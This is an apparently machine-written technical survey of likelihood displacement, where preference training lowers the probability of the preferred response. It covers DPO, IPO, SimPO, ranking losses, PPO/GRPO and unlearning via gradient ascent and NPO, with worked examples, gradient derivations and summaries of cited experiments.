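# Likelihood displacement beyond DPO: unlearning, other preference losses and reinforcement learning

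## Likelihood displacement, negative gradients and the methods compared

Likelihood displacement is a side effect of training a language model on preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one. The training loss falls as intended, but the model becomes less likely to produce the better answer than it was before training. Researchers have studied the effect mostly in direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method for fitting a model to human judgements. Every DPO update pushes against the worse answer. Many other training methods also push against responses, including those that remove private or dangerous knowledge from a model and those that teach it to reason by trial and error, so they could in principle have the same side effect.

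### How a model assigns probability to a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, $x$ is the text so far, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The probabilities add up to one, so a token can gain only if others lose. For a whole response $y$ of $n$ tokens, the probability is the product over positions, each token conditioned on the ones before it:

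$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

The product of a few hundred numbers below one is tiny, so researchers track its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms, a log-probability of −247, which is not unusual, corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. A fall of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7, and a fall of 5 divides it by about 148. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) points out that longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, so the raw value is of little use for judging the effect of training. The useful measure is how much the log-probability of the same response changes between two points in training.

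### What the DPO loss depends on

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a simpler route to a goal that developers had pursued with reinforcement learning. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers to it: the chosen response $y^+$, which a human or AI rater preferred, and the rejected response $y^-$. A frozen copy of the model, usually taken just before training, serves as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $\Delta^+$ be the chosen response's log-probability under the model minus its log-probability under the reference model, and let $\Delta^-$ be the same difference for the rejected response. The loss for one example is

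$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta^+ - \Delta^-\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant, often 0.1. A second form of the loss uses the margin $M$, which is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The square bracket is then the model's margin minus the reference model's margin, and the loss is

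$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta (M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

This formula depends on the two log-probabilities only through their difference. Suppose the chosen response starts at −20 and the rejected one at −22, for a margin of 2. Before training, the model equals its reference, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training moves the chosen response up to −15, making it 148 times more likely, and the rejected one down to −27, the margin becomes 12 and the loss, with $\beta$ at 0.1, falls to 0.31. If training instead moves the chosen response *down* to −25, making it 148 times less likely, and the rejected one down to −37, the margin and loss are the same. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that DPO optimizes the relative margin and does not directly constrain either likelihood, or how the model redistributes probability over all the other possible outputs.

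The second case is common in practice. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, on 100 preference pairs. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, while that of the rejected responses fell further, from −258.9 to −436.9. The margin therefore grew from 11.7 to 128.6, which is a large improvement by DPO's measure even though the chosen responses became less likely.

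Even with a large margin over the reference model, the chosen response may be less likely than the rejected one. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of their training pairs. This ranking failure is different from displacement, since a chosen response can lose most of its probability and still be more likely than the rejected one.

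Rafailov and colleagues show that the DPO gradient has two parts. One raises the log-probability of the chosen response, and the other, called the negative gradient, lowers that of the rejected response. The other methods compared here also have a negative gradient. DPO scales both parts by a weight that shrinks as the model widens the margin between the two responses. The negative gradient caused trouble even in the original experiments, where a naive version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

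### The definition, and a result on a single prompt

The name and standard definition of likelihood displacement come from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). It occurs when training reduces a preference loss but also lowers the log-probability of the chosen responses, averaged over the dataset. The same test applies to a single pair, without the averaging. The definition places no condition on the rejected response, but for a single pair under DPO, if the loss and the chosen response's log-probability both fall, the rejected response's log-probability must fall further.

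Usage varies slightly. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) follows Razin and colleagues' definition, whereas *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" for DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero. Razin and colleagues' broader definition is better for comparing methods because it does not presuppose how far probabilities fall.

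Other researchers had proposed several explanations for likelihood displacement: too little model capacity to fit all the pairs, interference between pairs, long responses that share many tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment that removes most of these possible causes. Their prompts present a statement and ask the model whether it would say such a thing, and the chosen and rejected answers are single tokens, such as "Yes" over "No". After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt. They repeated this with up to ten different prompts, discarding any run in which the loss rose at any step.

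Llama-3-8B's probability for the chosen response "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when the model was trained on a single example. Interference from other examples cannot explain the drop, and neither can limited capacity, since a model with eight billion parameters can learn one token. Without supervised fine-tuning, the probability still fell from 0.94 to 0.10.

Razin and colleagues' figures of 0.99 and 0.03 mark the largest drop between any earlier and any later step, averaged over runs, rather than the change from the start of training to the end. The probability of "Yes" rose by 0.53 on average in the first five steps, so it cannot have started above 0.47 on average, and then it collapsed. The fall from start to finish, which the formal definition uses, is therefore less than half the reported drop. The result still shows that DPO can take almost all the probability away from a chosen answer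 that the model had already learned to give, but it is a weaker measure of how much worse off the model was than before training.

### Benign and catastrophic displacement

When the chosen response loses probability, how much this matters depends on which responses become more likely. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those responses are as preferable as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially less preferable, for instance because they mean the opposite.

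The "Yes" result is benign by this standard, because by step 100 about 0.97 of the probability had moved to other tokens that give the same answer, namely "yes" and the versions of "yes" and "Yes" that begin with a space.

Likelihood displacement occurred when the two answers in the pair were similar in meaning. Training the small model OLMo-1B to favour "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and after five steps "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average. When Llama-3-8B was trained to favour "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained in some runs. Both shifts were temporary, so whether they are observed can depend on when training stops. By step 100, OLMo's probability had settled on variants of "no". "Sure" was far above its starting value in all five usable runs, so that pair shows no displacement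 under the before-and-after definition.

In a second, more practical experiment, Razin and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was already trained to refuse many harmful requests, and ran DPO to make it refuse more of them. Its refusal rate on the training prompts instead dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both the chosen and the rejected response were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and probability shifted from refusals to other kinds of response.

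Developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction-following, which suggests that likelihood displacement is often harmless there. But in mathematics, where only a few responses may be correct, almost any displacement from a correct response is catastrophic.

### The other methods

*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. The data to remove is called the forget set, and the data on which the model's behavior should not change is called the retain set. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to lower the probability of every text in the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent tends to end in catastrophic collapse, where the model quickly loses its general abilities and produces gibberish. Their alternative, negative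 preference optimization (NPO), uses the DPO loss without the chosen response, and its gradient shrinks for texts that the model has already unlearned.

IPO and SimPO are both close to DPO. IPO, from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), sets a target for the margin instead of rewarding ever larger ones. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains, the loss is lowest when the model's margin exceeds the reference model's by a fixed constant. SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, drops the reference model and compares the two responses by their average log-probability per token, again with a target for the difference. RRHF and SLiC-HF, which belong to an older family of ranking losses, penalize the model until the chosen response outranks the rejected one. Both also add a separate term that directly raises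 the chosen response's probability.

In reinforcement learning, the current model writes the responses, rather than learning from ready-made pairs, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. The update depends on each response's advantage, which is its score minus the average score expected for its prompt. A positive advantage pushes the response's probability up, and a negative one pushes it down. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for this when DPO appeared, normally uses a second network to estimate the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their scores as the baseline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as making the model more like the answers marked correct and less like the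 others.

These methods differ in whether the loss also raises the probability of a good response, which might offset the damage from lowering the probability of another, and in where the responses come from. Off-policy training uses a fixed set of responses, while on-policy training uses responses just sampled from the current model.

| Method | Does it push a good response up? | Source of the responses |
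|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes, the chosen response | Fixed dataset |
| Gradient ascent | No | Fixed dataset (forget set) |
| NPO | No | Fixed dataset (forget set) |
| IPO | Yes, the chosen response | Fixed dataset |
| SimPO | Yes, the chosen response | Fixed dataset |
| Ranking losses | Yes, the chosen response, often with an extra term | Fixed dataset |
| PPO | Yes, samples with a positive advantage | Current model |
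| GRPO | Yes, samples that beat their group's average | Current model |

The answers in the second column need qualifying, because an offline method can still train on the model's own output. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) classes DPO, IPO and SLiC as offline because they draw no fresh samples from the model during training. In the refusal experiment, however, Razin and colleagues sampled both responses from the model they were about to train, and they call such pairs on-policy. Meng and colleagues did something similar in half of their experiments and more cautiously call it "closer to" on-policy. By the stricter usage, this is still off-policy training, because the pairs stay the same after the first update changes the model. The refusal result therefore shows that sampling the pairs from the model beforehand does not prevent displacement,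 but it leaves open whether fresh samples at every step would.

The answer to the first question also determines where the idea of displacement applies. A drop in the chosen response's probability is meaningful for DPO, IPO, SimPO and the ranking losses because each of their training examples includes a chosen response. In PPO and GRPO, the nearest equivalent is a correct or high-scoring response, but the set of samples changes at every step, so an experimenter has to set aside specific correct responses and track their probabilities through training.

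Gradient ascent and NPO target only texts that are supposed to lose probability, so a drop in the probability of those texts means the method is working. In unlearning, the counterpart of displacement is unintended change in anything that was not a target: answers about the retain set, general abilities, and what the model now says in place of the forgotten text. Some change in these is legitimate. Zhang and colleagues define the ideal outcome as a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone, and that model would also differ from the original on questions related to the forgotten material. The damage is the distance from that retrained model, which is usually too expensive to build, so researchers use proxies such as performance on the retain set.

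## How pushing one response down moves the others

When a negative gradient lowers the probability of one response, the total probability of the others rises by the same amount. This shift is easiest to follow at a single position in a text, in a model that can adjust each token's score, or logit, independently of everything else.

### A push down on its own

Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$, and let $y$ be the token that training pushes down. Differentiating the softmax shows how the log-probability of $y$ depends on each logit:

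$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i = y] - p_i$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ equals 1 for the token $y$ and 0 for all others. To lower $\log p_y$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ moves each logit against this derivative:

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad \text{for } i \neq y$$

Every other token's logit therefore rises in proportion to the probability that the token already had. A token at 80% gets a lift twenty times as large as a token at 4%. But the softmax compares logits with one another, so a token whose logit rises only a little can still lose probability. With four tokens and steps of size 1:

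| Token | Probability before | Change in logit, first step | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.890 | 0.949 |
| B | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.087 | 0.042 |
| C | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| y | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

B and C lose almost half their probability in one step, although nothing penalised them. A gains 0.090, but only 0.008 of that comes from $y$, which had little probability to begin with, and the rest comes from B and C.

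A short calculation shows which tokens gain. For a small step, the change in a token's log-probability is the change in its own logit minus the average change over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. With the logit changes above, a token other than $y$ gains only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

In the example, the threshold is 0.654, and only A is above it. The sum of squares is large when the model is confident, so the threshold is highest when training pushes down an unlikely token in a confident model. If all tokens start equally likely, the threshold is zero and every token except $y$ gains. The threshold is also low when the penalised token is likely. Pushing down A instead of $y$ from the same starting point lowers A from 0.80 to 0.743 and raises the other three tokens, with B rising to 0.198.

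Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They proved it for logistic regression on fixed input features, where the logits follow the same update as above. In this setting, the penalised token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains some. Likely tokens also tend to gain at the expense of unlikely ones, and this tends to be stronger when the distribution is peaked or the penalised token is unlikely. They use the stronger effect for unlikely tokens to explain why off-policy training is riskier. A response written by a person or another model often has low probability under the current model, whereas a response the current model has just sampled tends to have higher probability.

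The push also doesn't weaken as $y$ becomes less likely. The logit of $y$ falls by $\eta(1 - p_y)$ at each step, which approaches the full step size $\eta$ as $p_y$ approaches zero. In ordinary training towards a token, the same factor shrinks to zero as the model learns the token. A loss with a negative gradient therefore needs another term to weaken the push, such as the weight in DPO that shrinks as the margin grows. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of vision-language models, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. It argues that DPO's weight often doesn't reduce the push on them enough.

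### Squeezing in language models

A real network cannot set its logits independently, because the same parameters produce the logits for every text. Ren and Sutherland handle this with a formula for how one training step on a text $x_u$ changes the model's predictions after another text $x_o$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x_o)\; \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\; \mathcal{G}(x_u)$$

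The rightmost factor, $\mathcal{G}$, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the training text, and it is the only factor that depends on the loss. $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how far a change in the logits at $x_u$ carries over to the logits at $x_o$. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability through the softmax. The four-token example is the special case in which changes carry over perfectly within one context and not at all between contexts. In a trained network, they carry over imperfectly within a context and to some extent between contexts. When the pair trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, learning from a picture of a 4 also raised the probability of the answer "4" for pictures of a 9, because the network represents the two similarly.

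They then tested the account on language models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs at a time. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked many responses besides the two in the pair, including paraphrases of each, answers to unrelated questions and strings of random words. All of these became less likely during DPO. The rejected response fell faster than its paraphrases, and the chosen response fell more slowly than its paraphrases, as expected if each push acts most strongly on its target and spreads to similar texts.

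To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at every position in each chosen response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. In ordinary fine-tuning, the log-probability of the chosen response had risen less, from −130 to −90. This is good evidence that the model's predictions became far more concentrated, but weaker evidence that the tokens ranked first before training were the ones that gained, because the top token at a position can change during training. The top-ranked tokens also need not form a sentence that the model would ever write, because the model predicts each one from the preceding words of the chosen response.

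An intervention gives stronger support. If unlikely rejected responses make squeezing worse, making them more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran the preliminary fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses. During DPO, the other responses then lost probability more slowly, and the top-ranked tokens gained it more slowly. With ChatGPT as the judge, their model won 47% of comparisons against the standard pipeline before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the second figure was 60%. The gain is in the direction the theory predicts, but squeezing may not explain the whole gain, because the two pipelines also differ in how much text the model saw before DPO.

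### Adding the push up

In a preference pair the push down comes with a push up, and this changes the calculation completely when both answers are single tokens. The derivative of the margin with respect to logit $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial (\log p_{+} - \log p_{-})}{\partial z_i} = (\mathbf{1}[i = +] - p_i) - (\mathbf{1}[i = -] - p_i) = \mathbf{1}[i = +] - \mathbf{1}[i = -]$$

where + stands for the chosen token and − for the rejected one. The two $p_i$ terms, which caused the squeezing, cancel. The chosen logit goes up, the rejected logit goes down by the same amount, and no other logit moves, so the chosen token has to gain probability whatever the step size. Take the same four tokens again, with B as the chosen token and $y$ as the rejected one. A step of size 1 raises B from 0.15 to 0.326 and lowers A from 0.80 to 0.639. The favourite now pays for the update instead of profiting from it.

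With free logits, a preference pair cannot cause likelihood displacement. This also holds for longer responses, because a model with separate logits for every context would raise the probability of each token of the chosen response in its own context without changing it elsewhere. Displacement requires parameters that several tokens or contexts share. Longer responses run through more contexts, so shared parameters have more opportunities to cause displacement.

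Two theorems about the one-token case seem to disagree because they differ in which parameters training may change. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proved in their Theorem 1 that DPO raises the chosen token's probability and lowers the rejected token's. In Razin and colleagues' Theorem 1, the chosen token's probability can fall. It did fall in their experiments, for example when the probability of "Yes" collapsed in Llama-3-8B.

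A language model's main network turns the text so far into a list of numbers $h$, the hidden state. The last layer holds a list of the same length for each token $v$, its unembedding $W_v$. The token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, $z_v = \langle W_v, h\rangle$, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen token never loses probability if the hidden state is frozen, only the last layer is trained, and the model spreads its probability evenly over some set of tokens. Razin and colleagues prove this without assuming the even spread. In both proofs, the softmax terms cancel as they do for free logits.

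Once training can also change the hidden state, the cancellation is no longer enough. A step that widens the margin moves $h$ in the direction $W_+ - W_-$, and this changes the logit of *every* token. Adding the contributions of the two stages gives

$$\Delta z_v \;\propto\; \langle W_v,\, W_+ - W_- \rangle + (\mathbf{1}[v = +] - \mathbf{1}[v = -])\,\lVert h \rVert^2$$

where $\lVert h \rVert^2$ is the inner product of $h$ with itself. The second term is the push from the last layer and always favours the chosen token. The first can favour some third token even more.

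In an invented example with three tokens, the unembeddings are (2, 2) for the chosen token, (2, 0) for the rejected one and (0, 6) for a bystander, and the hidden state is (1.72, 0.80). The starting probabilities are about 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. The difference $W_+ - W_-$ is (0, 2), so the formula gives logit changes, per unit of step size, of about +7.6 for the chosen token, −3.6 for the rejected one and +12 for the bystander. Their probability-weighted average is about +8.2. The chosen token's logit rises by less than this average, so its probability falls, and the bystander gains the probability that the other two tokens lose.

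Razin and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the chosen token gains less probability, or loses more, when its unembedding is more closely aligned with the rejected token's, and when tokens that the model considers likely are aligned with the difference between the two unembeddings. In Theorem 2, they show that the tokens best aligned with this difference gain the most. This could explain why training a model to favour "No" over "Never" shifts probability from "No" to "Yes". Unembeddings tend to encode meaning, and subtracting "Never" from "No" removes much of the meaning they share, so the difference may point towards a word with neither meaning.

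Razin and colleagues conclude that the squeezing effect does not fully capture why displacement occurs, since adding the upward push prevents any displacement in the setting where Ren and Sutherland proved the effect. Ren and Sutherland agree that the pushes cancel when the contexts are identical, but maintain that squeezing still dominates when the contexts differ. The contexts do differ for ordinary responses, because the model is continuing two different texts after the first word on which the answers disagree. Both positions are correct within their scope. Squeezing cannot explain the one-token experiments, which need a trained hidden state. It can act at the later positions of a long rejected response, where no upward push opposes it directly, but it reaches the chosen response only through shared parameters. It applies most directly to gradient ascent and NPO, which have no upward push.

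### The general update

For responses of any length, a more economical calculation ignores individual tokens and follows only the log-probabilities of the two whole responses. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to all of the model's parameters, which is the direction of change that raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected response. Any loss that depends on the model only through these two log-probabilities changes the parameters by

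$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(d_w\, g_w - d_l\, g_l)$$

The chosen weight $d_w$ is how fast the loss falls as the chosen log-probability rises, and the rejected weight $d_l$ is how fast it falls as the rejected log-probability drops. For a small step, the change in a log-probability is the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta\left(d_w \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - d_l \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\right)$$

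$$\Delta \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx \eta\left(d_w \langle g_w, g_l \rangle - d_l \lVert g_l \rVert^2\right)$$

Yuan and colleagues derived these equations for margin-based losses and called the effect gradient entanglement, because the change in each response depends on the gradient of the other. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended them to losses that score the two responses separately. The model and the data determine the directions $g_w$ and $g_l$, and the loss sets only their weights.

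In DPO the weights are equal, so the margin grows in proportion to $\lVert g_w - g_l \rVert^2$. This is never negative, so a small enough step on a single pair cannot shrink the margin. The step can still lower the chosen response's probability or raise the rejected one's. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them, $\rho$, is 0.7. Their inner product is 1 × 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. With both weights equal to 1 and the step size left out, the chosen response's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 and the rejected one's by 1.4 − 4 = −2.6. The margin grows by 2.2 even though both responses become less likely.

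Changing the balance of the weights changes the outcome:

| Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.4 | −2.6 | +2.2 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.6 | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| 3 | 1 | +1.6 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.4 | −0.4 |

The last row shows ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response. It also raises the likelihood of the rejected response, here by more than that of the chosen one, which narrows the margin between them. Separating two similar responses requires some downward push on the rejected one, but too much also lowers the likelihood of the chosen one.

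Chen and colleagues worked out the range in between. When the gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that $\rho$ is positive, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls if

$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert g_l \rVert}{\lVert g_w \rVert} \;<\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;<\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert g_l \rVert}{\lVert g_w \rVert}$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. In the example it runs from 1.4 to about 2.86. DPO's ratio of 1 lies below the band, where both responses fall. Above the band, both rise. The band narrows as the gradients become more alike, and at a cosine of 0.95 it would run only from 1.9 to about 2.1. If the cosine is zero or negative, any two positive weights will raise the chosen response and lower the rejected one.

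Because a cosine cannot exceed 1, the lower limit for DPO means that the chosen response can become less likely only when the rejected response has the longer gradient. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response's gradient is often longer. One possible reason, based on the softmax derivative, is that an unlikely token contributes a lot to the gradient, while a token the model is sure of contributes almost nothing. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO makes $g_w$ shorter, and pushing the rejected responses down makes $g_l$ longer. This would fit Ren and Sutherland's finding that log-probabilities fall faster in DPO after longer fine-tuning, although they attribute the faster fall to more peaked predictions.

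Chen and colleagues also tested the band by intervening in training. Their method, reward calibration, rescales the two weights during training to keep their ratio near $\lVert g_l \rVert / \lVert g_w \rVert$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, calibrated runs more often lowered the likelihood of the rejected response while preserving that of the chosen one, usually after a short initial phase. The effect on ability is less clear. The average benchmark score of Mistral-7B after DPO rose from 24.3 to 36.4 with calibration, but that of Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 44.8 to 45.3. The uncalibrated Mistral model scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gets about 25%, but it solved 37.6% of a set of school mathematics problems, about as many as the calibrated model. A general loss of ability would probably have lowered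 the mathematics score too, so the large gain may be due more to a quirk of that run or its evaluation than to displacement.

### Why similar responses have aligned gradients

The gradient of a response is the sum of the contributions of its tokens. Where two responses contain the same token in a similar context, its contributions point in similar directions, so the push up and the push down largely cancel. They need not cancel exactly. For example, if a shared word has probability 0.9 after the chosen opening and 0.8 after the rejected one, the push up on its logit is proportional to 0.1 and the push down to 0.2. If the two contexts share their logits, the word becomes less likely in both. Yuan and colleagues' Theorem 3 covers this case for responses that differ in one word and then continue identically. In the chosen response, the differing word becomes more likely and every later word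 becomes less likely, with a larger total decrease when the shared ending is longer.

They checked this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer gained probability when the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It lost some when both answers continued with "sentiment", and lost more when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The single-word result is consistent with Razin and colleagues' theorem, under which training the hidden state can lower the chosen answer's probability but doesn't always do so.

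Counting shared words is a poor guide for real data, however. Razin and colleagues' Theorem 3 traces the effect in longer responses to the hidden states, which can be similar even when the wording is not. From it they derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $H^+$ for the sum of the hidden states along the chosen response, and $H^-$ for the sum along the rejected one,

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

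This has the same form as the DPO update for the chosen response, with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the chosen response will become less likely. To test this, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large set of responses rated by AI, and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Without exception, the higher a group's score, the more likelihood its chosen responses lost, and in the groups with low scores the chosen responses became more likely. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, was not a useful predictor. In pairs with high scores the rejected response was often the longer one, because nearly all hidden states have positive inner products with one another and a longer rejected response adds more of these products to the score.

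In the experiment where training a model to refuse more made it refuse less, pairs of two refusals tended to score high, as did pairs of two harmful answers. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, the drop in refusals disappeared. Adding a loss term that directly raised the chosen response's probability also prevented the drop, but filtering increased refusals more.

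### Limits of the analysis

The update equations are first-order approximations, exact only for infinitely small steps. In the four-token example, the first-order formula predicts that the log-probability of A will rise by 0.146, but it actually rises by 0.107. The formula gets the direction right but overestimates the rise by about a third, and such errors add up over thousands of steps. The gradients and weights also change during training, so a run can start inside the band and leave it, or start outside and enter it. Chen and colleagues therefore use their equations to determine the direction of change at a given moment, not to predict whole trajectories. Ren and Sutherland must also assume that the relative influence of one training text on others stays fairly stable during training. They checked this experimentally, but it is still an approximation.

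Both update equations also describe plain gradient descent on a single pair. In practice, each step averages over a batch, and optimizers such as AdamW, which Chen and colleagues used, rescale each parameter's update separately, so the actual step is no longer a weighted difference of $g_w$ and $g_l$. Razin and colleagues show for one-token answers that training on a second pair can lower the probability of the first pair's chosen answer. This happens if the second pair rejects that answer, but it can also happen when the two pairs have no answer in common. Under the first prompt, if the second pair's chosen answer is already more likely than its rejected one, training on the second pair tends to shift probability towards that chosen answer.

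Extending the analysis to reinforcement learning takes more work, because the training responses change at every step and the updates can push some tokens harder than others. Ren and Sutherland left that case open, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) later addressed it for GRPO using a score for each token's influence. Even for a fixed pair, the two update equations cover only the chosen and rejected responses, so they can show that both are losing probability but not whether a paraphrase or a harmful answer is gaining it.

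## Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization in unlearning

Unlearning is the simplest setting for studying a negative gradient, because the texts to be forgotten have no preferred alternative whose probability the loss would raise. An unlearned model can fail by giving these texts either too much or too little probability compared with a model retrained on the retain set alone. The retrained model can still predict many of the words in the forgotten texts without having been trained on them, so an unlearned model that gives those words almost no probability is also wrong.

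Much of the evidence comes from the TOFU benchmark (Task of Fictitious Unlearning). GPT-4 generated 200 fictitious authors and 20 question-answer pairs about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20). The model cannot have learned about these authors elsewhere, and retraining without the removed authors takes only another short fine-tuning run.

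TOFU has two main scores. The first, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question about a forgotten author, the evaluator divides the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a correct paraphrase, all adjusted for length. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This threshold is lenient, because a high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and the 1% task has just 40 questions with which to detect one. The second score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on retained authors, real authors and general facts, so it drops to zero if any of them does.

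### Why gradient ascent does not stop

Gradient ascent minimizes the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \text{forget set}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

A log-probability can be at most zero, but it has no lower limit. Reducing a text's probability from 1 to 10⁻¹⁰ lowers the loss by as much as reducing it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰, although the second reduction has no noticeable effect.

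The push also grows as a token is forgotten, because it is proportional to $1 - p$ for a token with probability $p$. Gradient ascent therefore pushes about a hundred times harder on a forgotten token at 0.001 than on a memorised one at 0.99. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a linear classifier, where an unlearned example's gradient stays about as large as the input itself, so every further step moves the model by a constant amount.

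*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the excessive unlearning to the factor $1/p$ in $\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\nabla p$. This factor grows without limit as the model forgets, but with a softmax $\nabla p$ shrinks in proportion to $p$, so the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the logit levels off at 1. Gradient ascent therefore continues to lower the logit without accelerating indefinitely or slowing down.

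### Removing the chosen response from DPO

NPO adds the missing brake. Zhang and colleagues treat each text in the forget set as a rejected response that has no chosen partner. Let $s = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is how far the text's log-probability has fallen since the start. Deleting the chosen term from the DPO loss, and rescaling, leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta s)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta s}\right)\right]$$

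The reference model is the model before unlearning. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss starts at 13.9 and cannot fall below zero. This lower limit comes from the 1 inside the logarithm. Without the 1, the formula would be twice the gradient ascent loss plus a constant.

Differentiating gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each text:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\beta s}}$$

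In the terms of the general update, the chosen weight is zero and the rejected weight is $W$.

| Fall in log-probability | Weight at β = 0.01 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.013 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |

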